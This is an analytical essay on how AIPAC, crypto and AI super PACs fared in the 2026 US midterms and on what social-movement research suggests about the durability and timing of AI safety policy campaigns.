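AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group, built its influence on access to lawmakers. For decades it lobbied members of both parties and left it to its supporters and friendly organisations to donate to campaigns. Congress approved military aid to Israel under Democratic and Republican presidents. In 2021 AIPAC began spending on elections itself, through a committee that could give to candidates and a super PAC called the United Democracy Project.

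At first the change seemed to work. Responsible Statecraft's *AIPAC dumped more than $55 million into losing midterm races* (2026) calculates that 69% of the super PAC's spending in 2022 and 87% in 2024 went to races where it got the result it wanted. In the 2024 Democratic primaries it helped to defeat Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, two House members who had criticised Israel. Bowman told Al Jazeera in 2026 that he would still be in Congress if he had kept his mouth shut, which gives members who believe him a reason to keep quiet too.

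Responsible Statecraft calculated that AIPAC's super PAC and several linked committees spent $84.1 million in 2026 on races decided by the day after the election, and that about $55.3 million of it, or 66%, went to races their preferred candidates lost. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes much of what AIPAC wants. More than half of the losing money went to Michigan, where the super PAC spent $31.5 million trying to stop Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, from winning a Senate seat. Without Michigan, the losing share falls to 45%, which would still be AIPAC's worst result in three elections but would look much less like a collapse.

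AIPAC had a high success rate when counted by races instead of dollars, but a donor who backed every incumbent would have done about as well. WhoFundsMyRep's *2026 Election Results and AIPAC Money* (2026) found that the candidates whom pro-Israel committees favoured had won 356 of 394 races, or 90%. Sitting members of Congress also won 90% of their races.

The reaction against AIPAC is easier to see in how candidates behaved. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, publicly refused its money and won a Senate seat by more than 12 points. *How did AIPAC-backed candidates fare in the US midterm elections?* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reposted from Al Jazeera) quotes a former Republican aide who said that taking AIPAC's support had been "a no-brainer" for most of her party a few years earlier, but no longer was. In October AIPAC announced that after this election it would stop endorsing candidates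 and giving money directly to them. *AIPAC Isn’t Retreating. Here’s How It’s Already Shaping the Next Congress* (Lacy, 2026) reports that AIPAC's super PAC had used legal loopholes to hide its part in several races until they were over.

Candidates gain by campaigning against AIPAC, and AIPAC hides its name. These are signs of lost legitimacy, but they don't show that election spending caused the loss. Many voters turned against Israel over the war in Gaza, and AIPAC also supported an unpopular war with Iran that had raised prices. A pro-Israel lobby with no super PAC would have lost support too. The spending probably added to the damage by giving critics a list of sums and names to publicise.

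AIPAC also remains influential. By Lacy's count, AIPAC or its super PAC spent money on 333 of the 473 seats up for election. But she also describes incumbents who signed on to bills blocking weapons transfers to Israel, hoping to keep their seats. Legislators can have more to fear from voters than from donors when enough voters care about an issue.

### Fairshake's win rate

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by difficulty:

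| Type of race | Races entered | Races won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake won 56% of its 18 competitive races, but including the 74 favourites it backed raises its win rate to 91%. If it had lost all 18, it could still have reported winning 80%. A group that won half of 18 close races, as chance would predict, could report winning 81 of 90 races, or 90%, if it also backed 72 candidates who were certain to win.

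Favourites are also cheap to support. In general elections, crypto super PACs spent a combined $10.4 million on 31 favourites who won, about $335,000 each. They spent $69.5 million on seven harder races that they lost, nearly $10 million each. About half of Fairshake's own $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

The largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the industry spent more than $64 million against him, the most crypto groups had ever spent on one race. Fairshake had spent $40 million to help Brown's opponent in 2024, and when Brown lost his seat that year, Coinbase's Brian Armstrong said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

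The two results suggest the national mood mattered more than crypto's money both times. Ohio voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and turned against his party in 2026. The advertising may still have moved some votes, and Brown might have won by more without it. Nobody can say whether he would have won against $64 million of opposition spending in an ordinary year.

White thinks members of Congress now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That is plausible, but Brown is a poor example of defiance because he had already softened his position on crypto before he ran again. He may also prefer not to face another $64 million in 2028, when the seat is next up for election. The industry may therefore have got part of what it wanted from Brown even though he won.

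Crypto groups did better in primaries than in general elections. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64%, backed winners. Fairshake won only one of four competitive general elections, in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent. The difference makes sense, because primary voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. But the industry also lost some primaries. It spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Democratic Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the Senate seat.

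### How much the AI groups spent

The published totals for AI groups range from $43 million to $250 million because they count different things. Federal filings are the best basis for comparison because super PACs must report what they spend for or against each candidate. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a database that collects these filings every six hours, and Gage's guide takes its $72.3 million total from that database.

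The research group OpenSecrets has the lowest of the other totals, as reported by the public radio station WYSU (2026). The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) counted only the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The highest totals include crypto spending, and one of them comes from *Election results*, a page of White's spending tracker.

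| Total | Whose spending it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs | To mid-July | WYSU |
| $59.2 million | Leading the Future and Public First only | To late October | The Intercept |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs | To 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, across 68 seats | To early November | Stan |
| $112 million | AI and crypto super PACs | General election only | White |
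| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs | Primaries and general election | White |

Fundraising totals are even larger, because the groups didn't spend everything they raised. Adding up a network's payments can also count the same money twice. For example, Leading the Future sent $10 million to each of its two party committees in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and those committees then spent it on candidates.

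According to federal filings, super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules or opposed the AI industry's influence spent $44.4 million, and those that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts all outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, so the AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of it.

### The Manhattan primary

AI groups spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. His supporters, including Public First and allied super PACs, spent $18–19 million. Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Sledge, using federal filings, found that Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would make Public First's share about $13 million.

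Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Lasher was the favourite and received $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

Leading the Future had promised to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost, but the group gained little else. Lasher had co-sponsored the AI law that made Bores a target, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that the group should have backed Bores. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, a person who knew the group's plans thought it unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Other politicians had less to fear once a repeat seemed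 unlikely.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But Bores then had more than twice as much advertising for him as against him, so we can't tell from his rise how voters reacted to the attacks alone.

Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". Both men have a point. Public First failed to elect a well-known champion of AI regulation, but legislators considering an AI bill now know that an industry attack may bring in even more money on their side.

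A cautious politician may also notice that neither network had spent much on Lasher, the winner. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). She could reasonably conclude that it is safe to vote for AI regulation but risky to lead the campaign for it. That would hurt advocates, who need someone to write the bills.

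Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, took the more confrontational course. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate, won in June, and said he would keep working on AI policy there.

### The AI networks in November

After the Bores race, the two networks became more cautious. They spent $50.7 million on primaries but by late October had put only $8.5 million into the general election. Sledge found that 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

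Leading the Future had early successes in the primaries. The Texas Tribune reported that one of its committees spent about $372,000 on advertising for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for a House seat in Texas. In November, however, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage attributes to it. It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whom it supported with $3.2 million according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

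The network spent less on the other two candidates who lost, about $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, though White records the Buckhout money as primary spending. If primary spending counts, the list of losses should probably also include Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican who lost in November after the network announced $600,000 for his primary. Most of the network's winners had safe seats.

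Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it would return in 2028. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First's results divided almost perfectly by party. The table shows the November races that Gage lists:

| Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
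| Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

Party seems to have mattered far more than which AI network backed a candidate. If voters had been rewarding candidates for supporting AI safety, the Republicans on this list should have done better. In one Florida district, Public First backed Singer and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, so the industry's candidate beat the safety candidate in a year when voters were supposedly rejecting the AI industry.

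Wiener's victory may matter most for policy, because he wrote California's main AI safety law and will be able to write federal bills. Public First also wanted Republican allies so that it would not depend on one party, but it gained very few. Brad Carson still told Politico that "we showed our might".

Anthropic's role in these campaigns was less direct than many accounts suggest. By the election it had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, double its original gift. According to Sledge, the company barred the use of its money for elections. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million of his own to the network. A restricted gift can still free other donations for campaigning, so critics have some reason to treat Anthropic as an election donor.

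### Campaigns against AI money

Some groups targeted the AI industry's political money. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI company employees and teachers' unions, said it aimed "to make AI money politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaign professionals, took a similar approach. Common Dreams reported that Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, had launched a website to show voters which candidates Leading the Future had helped.

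Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election and Tomorrow Together opposed six, and all of them lost. This 11-for-11 record needs the same scrutiny as Fairshake's. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. A group that picked vulnerable Republicans at random in 2026 would also have had a high success rate.

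The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is somewhat better evidence that attacks on AI money can work, because a swing to the Democrats can't explain it. But it is only one race, and he may have had other weaknesses.

If these campaigns do succeed, they could also hurt the movement for AI safety. Voters who learn to distrust all AI money may not distinguish between a donation from an investor who wants fewer rules and one from an Anthropic employee who wants more, and Andrabi wants voters to treat both the same way.

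### The data centre votes

The industry's clearest defeat came in local votes on data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures, and 40 went against the developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio held 21 of the data centre votes. Conneaut, Defiance and two other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more towns banned all data centres. Illinois had seven measures, some of which were only advisory.

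Opponents presumably put measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how the whole country would have voted. Polls suggest the exaggeration isn't very large. A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and in an October poll 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

These votes are better evidence of how the public feels about the industry than the congressional races, because voters were answering a question about data centres rather than choosing between parties. We can learn less from them about super PACs, because people worried about electricity bills, water and noise would have voted the same way if Leading the Future had never existed.

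### Why the money lost

The Democratic wave is the simplest explanation for most of the results. Republicans lost a Senate race in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and one in Texas, where White lists spending by crypto groups but none by AI groups. Graham could therefore have lost in South Carolina without AI money making any difference.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that support for AI was itself a liability. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost were rated AI "boosters". But the average Republican in Congress leaned towards supporting data centres, so many of the defeated Republicans would have been boosters even if no voter cared about AI. The evidence would be stronger if boosters had lost more often than sceptical Republicans in similar districts,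 but the article does not make that comparison.

How effective a group looks also depends on where it chooses to spend. Spending on safe seats makes it look powerful, while spending on struggling allies makes it look weak because they are often already losing. A low success rate in close races therefore can't show that the advertising drove voters away.

AI was also a much more prominent issue than either network had planned for. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, Newsweek reported, nearly twice the total spending of all the AI super PACs. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and made the subject central to his campaign. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said voters associated data centres with higher bills and tax breaks for the well connected. In such a campaign, support from an AI super PAC gave a candidate's opponents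 something else to criticise.

*Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some in the technology industry insisted the results were not a repudiation of AI. Given the wave, that view is reasonable for the congressional races, but it is much harder to defend for the local votes.

### Eth's forecast after the election

At first, Eth predicted that the AI industry would gain about as much power over Congress as crypto had. After Public First appeared, he expected the group to push back successfully and the fight between the two sides to make AI a more salient issue. He also thought Leading the Future's support might hurt candidates who accepted it.

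He was right that salience would rise. In June, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although no issue had risen faster. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name. Data centres and electricity bills probably did more to raise salience than the super PACs, which mostly avoided talking about AI.

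He thought Public First could manage with less money than its rival, but super PACs on its side of the argument spent 1.6 times as much as those on the industry's side. It is unclear whether Leading the Future's support hurt any candidate it backed. Andrews clearly thought Graham's links to the industry were worth attacking, but that doesn't show how many votes the attack won.

Politicians criticised the AI industry during the campaign, although the first forecast had also predicted that they would be nervous and hesitate to do so. Brown and Andrews attacked data centres directly, and Sledge told The Intercept that general election candidates were competing to appear more in favour of AI regulation. This is also evidence against Leicht's fear that a fight between two rich networks would frighten politicians away from the subject, at least while they are campaigning. It is not yet clear whether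 the industry can block almost any AI bill, which was the forecast's central prediction.

### What the next Congress could reveal

Deference is hard to see in election results, because they don't show when a senator quietly drops an AI bill to avoid an attack. Better evidence will come from the Congress that meets in January 2027, in the bills its members sponsor, the amendments they accept and the proposals that never reach a vote.

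Hearings will reveal little about the AI industry's influence over members of Congress, because questioning an unpopular industry carries almost no political risk. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has said technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Even votes for strict AI bills could mislead, because President Trump can veto what Congress passes. Democrats could support a bill that donors dislike while knowing that it won't become law. Their behaviour on a bill that he might sign, such as one that combines federal audits with limits on state laws, would be more informative. If a member praises AI safety in public but helps to weaken the audit rules in committee, the industry still has influence over that member.

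The money that went to safe seats may matter more at that stage than it did in the election. Sledge suggested that the networks might want "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Researchers could compare Moskowitz and the other winners whom Leading the Future supported with colleagues of similar views who received nothing, and could do the same for Public First's winners. If Ricketts, Public First's only Republican winner on Gage's list, votes for safeguards that most of his party opposes, that would be some evidence that its spending on Republicans was worthwhile.

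The crypto industry's main digital assets bill stalled in the Senate in 2026, and Brown has more reason than anyone to oppose it. If he helps pass it on terms the industry likes, the $64 million spent against him may have had an effect even though he won.

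## How far these cases apply to AI policy

Prohibition, same-sex marriage and the Common Core are well known partly because each ended dramatically. No one writes the history of most campaigns that win a small law and quietly keep it, or that give up after a few years. Famous cases can therefore show what is possible, but not how often it happens. The repeal of Prohibition shows that Americans can undo even a constitutional amendment, and the marriage campaign shows that a cause can rely on a few rich donors and still win lasting rights. AI Impacts gives a similar warning about its own advice for activists, which draws mainly on environmentalism, because evidence from one movement can easily mislead.

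### How famous cases mislead

Suppose a historian studies ten successful movements and finds that all ten had inspiring leaders. She can't conclude that inspiring leaders bring success until she knows how many failed movements had them too. Social scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

The sociologist Doug McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, describes a study that didn't select communities because they had protested. He and Hilary Boudet started with 20 American communities where developers had proposed risky energy projects, and then looked for opposition. Only one community produced a movement, and it held 24 of the 28 protests they counted. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project. Anyone who had studied only the community with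 a movement would have thought that danger reliably produces resistance.

Academic journals also favour the best-known movements. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 45 articles from five leading journals, which together analysed 54 movements or organisations. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism) found a weak effect or none. Of the 30 analyses of other movements, 13 found a weak, absent or negative effect. Even these smaller movements were important enough for a sociologist to study, so a typical campaign presumably does worse.

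Researchers also struggle to show who deserves credit for a change. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell, which planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an offshore oil rig in the North Sea. Sales fell, especially in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, points out that even here someone else, such as a politician, might have changed the company's mind. Credit is much harder to assign in the marriage campaign, which lasted more than 20 years and involved lawyers, donors, canvassers and relatives.

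The histories do not provide independent evidence either, because campaigns copy one another. The opponents of Prohibition borrowed the Anti-Saloon League's method, and Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's. A single event can also affect several causes, as the 1994 election affected both climate policy and gun control.

### William Gamson's 53 groups

The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid relying on famous cases in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). *What Works?* (Fuller 2005) reports that Gamson took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds that had challenged American institutions between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents had come to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for had gained anything. A group that won acceptance but no gains had been co-opted, which is what critics of insider strategies fear will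 happen to AI safety groups.

According to Fuller, 49% of the groups Gamson studied achieved most or all of the gains they sought. This is a much better estimate of how often challengers succeed than any collection of famous movements could give. But Gamson counted gains made during a campaign and its aftermath, so his figure doesn't show how many of those gains lasted for decades.

Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Groups with a central leadership, a formal organisation and no serious internal splits also tended to do better. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents, such as revolutionaries, usually failed. These results are encouraging for advocates who want AI companies to accept testing, but less encouraging for a movement divided over Anthropic.

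The single-issue result may partly reflect what groups asked for. Single-issue groups often have modest aims, which are easier to achieve however a group is organised. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) statistically analysed several factors in Gamson's data together. They found that threatening to replace or destroy established groups was a serious handicap and that strong alliances helped. Specific and limited goals also mattered, but less.

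Jack Goldstone rejected Gamson's main conclusion in 1980. If good organisation produces success, well-organised groups should win sooner. Goldstone modelled when the groups succeeded and found that neither their organisation nor their tactics made a difference. He thought broad national crises mattered most. If he was right, the argument between insiders and outsiders matters less than whether a group can survive until a crisis and then offer politicians a plan.

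Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, describes the dispute that followed. Frey and colleagues later tried three versions of the sample, including one with Goldstone's corrections, and still found that internal splits and the aim of replacing opponents reduced a group's chances. They recommended combining the two explanations, which seems the most reasonable reading. However, every reanalysis used the same 53 groups, so none is an independent test. Critics also noted that many of the groups were trade unions, and that one group's success could depend on another's.

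In Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, Gamson complained that Goldstone had lost sight of the actual histories, but he also repeated his earlier admission that, in studying his groups, he had "ripped each from its historical context". None of those groups faced television, super PACs or a technology that changed every few months.

His results also apply better to some AI groups than to others. Sociologists who study movements mostly look at organisations that mobilise ordinary citizens, as PauseAI does. CeSIA's private memos and the super PACs' advertising don't do this, so research on lobbying and campaign money is a better guide to them.

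### What six cases can tell us

Suppose, for illustration, that six earlier campaigns resemble the one for AI safety closely enough to compare, that all six won a policy, and that three of the policies lasted. Six cases are too few to establish much.

The calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every survival rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. The estimated rate is then the number of policies that lasted plus one, divided by the total number of policies plus two, or (3 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 50%. If the cases are independent and nobody chose them for their outcomes, the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between roughly 23% and 77%.

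| Policies that lasted | Estimated survival rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| 4 of 6 | 63% | 34% to 87% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 30 of 60 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

Judging one case differently moves the estimate from 50% to 63%, and these judgments are often debatable. Most states kept the Common Core standards but many abandoned the shared tests, so a researcher could count the campaign as a success or a failure. The third row shows the result if two of the six campaigns merely copied the others and so add no new information.

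Biased selection is a worse problem, because studying more cases doesn't fix it. Suppose 100 campaigns each won a policy, and 30 of those policies lasted. Historians cover 15 of the lasting policies because they changed the country, and 15 of the others because they collapsed spectacularly. A researcher who studied all 30 cases would estimate a survival rate of 50%, with an interval of about 36% to 64%, which excludes the true rate of 30%.

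The bias could also run the other way if historians write more about spectacular failures, such as Prohibition, than about quiet successes, such as the law on needle injuries in hospitals. In that case, policies last more often than the famous cases suggest. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so even the range from 23% to 77% is too narrow.

The survival rate also leaves out campaigns that never won a policy. If one campaign in four wins its policy and half of those policies last, only one campaign in eight wins a policy that lasts.

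### Where AI differs from the earlier causes

The survival rate of past policies would need adjusting before it could be applied to AI, most obviously because the opponents of AI policy have more money. Anthropic's share sale alone raised almost 3,000 times what super PACs that wanted lighter AI rules spent on the 2026 elections, so AI companies could spend far more if they thought a law threatened their business.

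AI policy involves large material stakes, which Amenta and colleagues list among the conditions that make a policy especially hard for a movement to change. Movements can still beat rich opponents, as the Anti-Saloon League beat the brewers. But the stakes make the tobacco bill, which failed after the companies turned against it, a more relevant precedent for AI. Tim Gill's state campaigns are less relevant because they won cheap races partly while his opponents weren't paying attention. AI companies and their investors already watch state legislators closely, as Alex Bores's experience shows.

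Military matters are on the same list. Amenta and colleagues cite a study that found no effect of antiwar movements on military spending, although other researchers have found that such movements had some influence. Regulating AI companies differs from setting a defence budget, but opponents can point to the rivalry with China to describe such rules as a danger to national security.

This makes the Kyoto treaty a more useful precedent. Senators rejected climate limits that exempted developing countries, and they would probably object to strict limits on American AI that didn't bind China. The marriage campaign's plan to win state by state becomes less useful, because a state like California can't negotiate with China, even though it can require safety reports. But rivalry can sometimes help the case for restriction. The League promoted Prohibition as a blow against Germany, and AI safety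 advocates can support chip export controls for reasons that appeal to people worried about China.

AI rules also go out of date quickly. A safety test written for today's models may miss what next year's can do, so an AI law could count as a durable win long after it stopped protecting anyone. Prohibition's supporters put their policy in the Constitution to make it hard to change. For AI, a law that lets a competent agency update the rules is probably more valuable than one that fixes them in place, even though a hostile president can weaken an agency more easily.

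This makes the work after a law passes more important, and protest seems to help least at that stage. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has most influence at the start, when politicians are deciding which problems to discuss. They also describe the Townsend Plan, a campaign for pensions of $200 a month. It quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but it couldn't give Congress coherent testimony. When its supporters later backed a bill with smaller pensions, opponents used the $200 demand to turn the public against it. The campaign still helped to increase spending on older people. But AI safety groups with popular demands and no technical staff could run into the same trouble, which is a point in favour of Segerie's quiet advisers.

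In AI policy, companies are on both sides. Carmakers backed the sulphur rule that survived a change of president, and Philip Morris supported the tobacco law of 2009, so an industry ally can help. Steedly and Foley's finding about alliances also supports this. But the companies in the climate partnership didn't deliver Republican votes, so advocates should ask which votes Anthropic can deliver before they accept its terms. A company can also change sides when its interests change.

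Sudden incidents may matter more than any of these differences. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Segerie judges that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's dispute with the Pentagon did more to raise awareness of AI risks than any open letter. This fits Goldstone's view that crises matter more than tactics. If so, advocates gain more from having a draft law and a trusted contact ready when an incident occurs than from years of general warnings.

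Somebody still has to explain what an incident means, though, and public campaigners may do this better than advisers who work in private. Segerie thinks Mythos made officials worry about cyberattacks but not yet about biological weapons or losing control of AI. McAdam likewise argues that people act on a danger only after they have come to see it as a shared threat, which is why 19 of his 20 communities stayed quiet. Politicians who have no prepared law to use can also improvise, as they did with the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

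### How much time there is

The Anti-Saloon League won the Eighteenth Amendment 26 years after its founding. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide 24 years after couples first sued for it in Hawaii. In late 2026, several forecasters expected AI systems to replace the best human AI researchers within a few years. If AI then speeds up its own development, the most dangerous period could begin and end before a campaign as long as either of these had finished.

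For anyone who believes those forecasts, the electoral calendar is a serious constraint. The 2026 elections have already decided who will write federal law until January 2029, and the next president won't take office until then. Money for the 2028 elections can influence politicians before the vote, but it can't put new ones in office any sooner. A president or a minister, however, can act within weeks. Access to the current White House is therefore more valuable, even for advocates who dislike its policies, and slowly changing public opinion is less valuable.

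The choice between seeking an executive order and campaigning for a law depends heavily on when the dangerous period is expected. Suppose an order would start now and last two years, while a public campaign would produce a law in ten years that then lasted for decades. The order would cover two-thirds of a dangerous period that fell in the next three years, and the law would cover all of one that came after year ten. Neither would cover any of the other period. With equal chances of success, the order is the better choice only if the early period is more than 60% likely. If the campaign is half as likely to succeed as the attempt to get an order, the threshold falls to about 43%.

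The example assumes the two efforts don't affect each other, but they probably would. If an order makes a later law less likely, as some believe Biden's did, advocates need to be more confident in the short forecasts before they ask for an order. If an order shows that testing works, it could make the law easier to pass.

The forecasts may also be wrong. Advocates who put everything into gaining access to one administration would then face its successor with few public supporters and perhaps a reputation for helping the other party. The Anti-Saloon League was also in a hurry, and it lost moderate supporters because its law was so strict. A group that thinks it has only three years will care little about a backlash in the fifth, and that neglect will hurt it if its forecast was too short.

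AI policy would need lasting rules even if the forecasts were correct, because forecasts of when a capability will arrive don't show how long it will stay dangerous. If AI replaces top researchers in 2028, governments will still need to inspect the systems in 2035, after at least two more presidential elections. Slow persuasion would then matter less for getting the first safeguards and more for keeping them.

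Public campaigns can also work quickly. The Townsend Plan built its huge membership in about a year, and public feeling helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws within weeks of the House vote. But in both cases, many people already had the grievance. Organisers who must first persuade the public that AI could escape human control will probably need longer.

Some measures that can be adopted quickly might help produce ones that take longer. If the safety audits the White House has demanded give auditors experience and get companies used to inspection, Congress could later write a working system into law instead of inventing one. The next president could cancel the audits, so advocates who welcome them have about two years to turn them into a statute.
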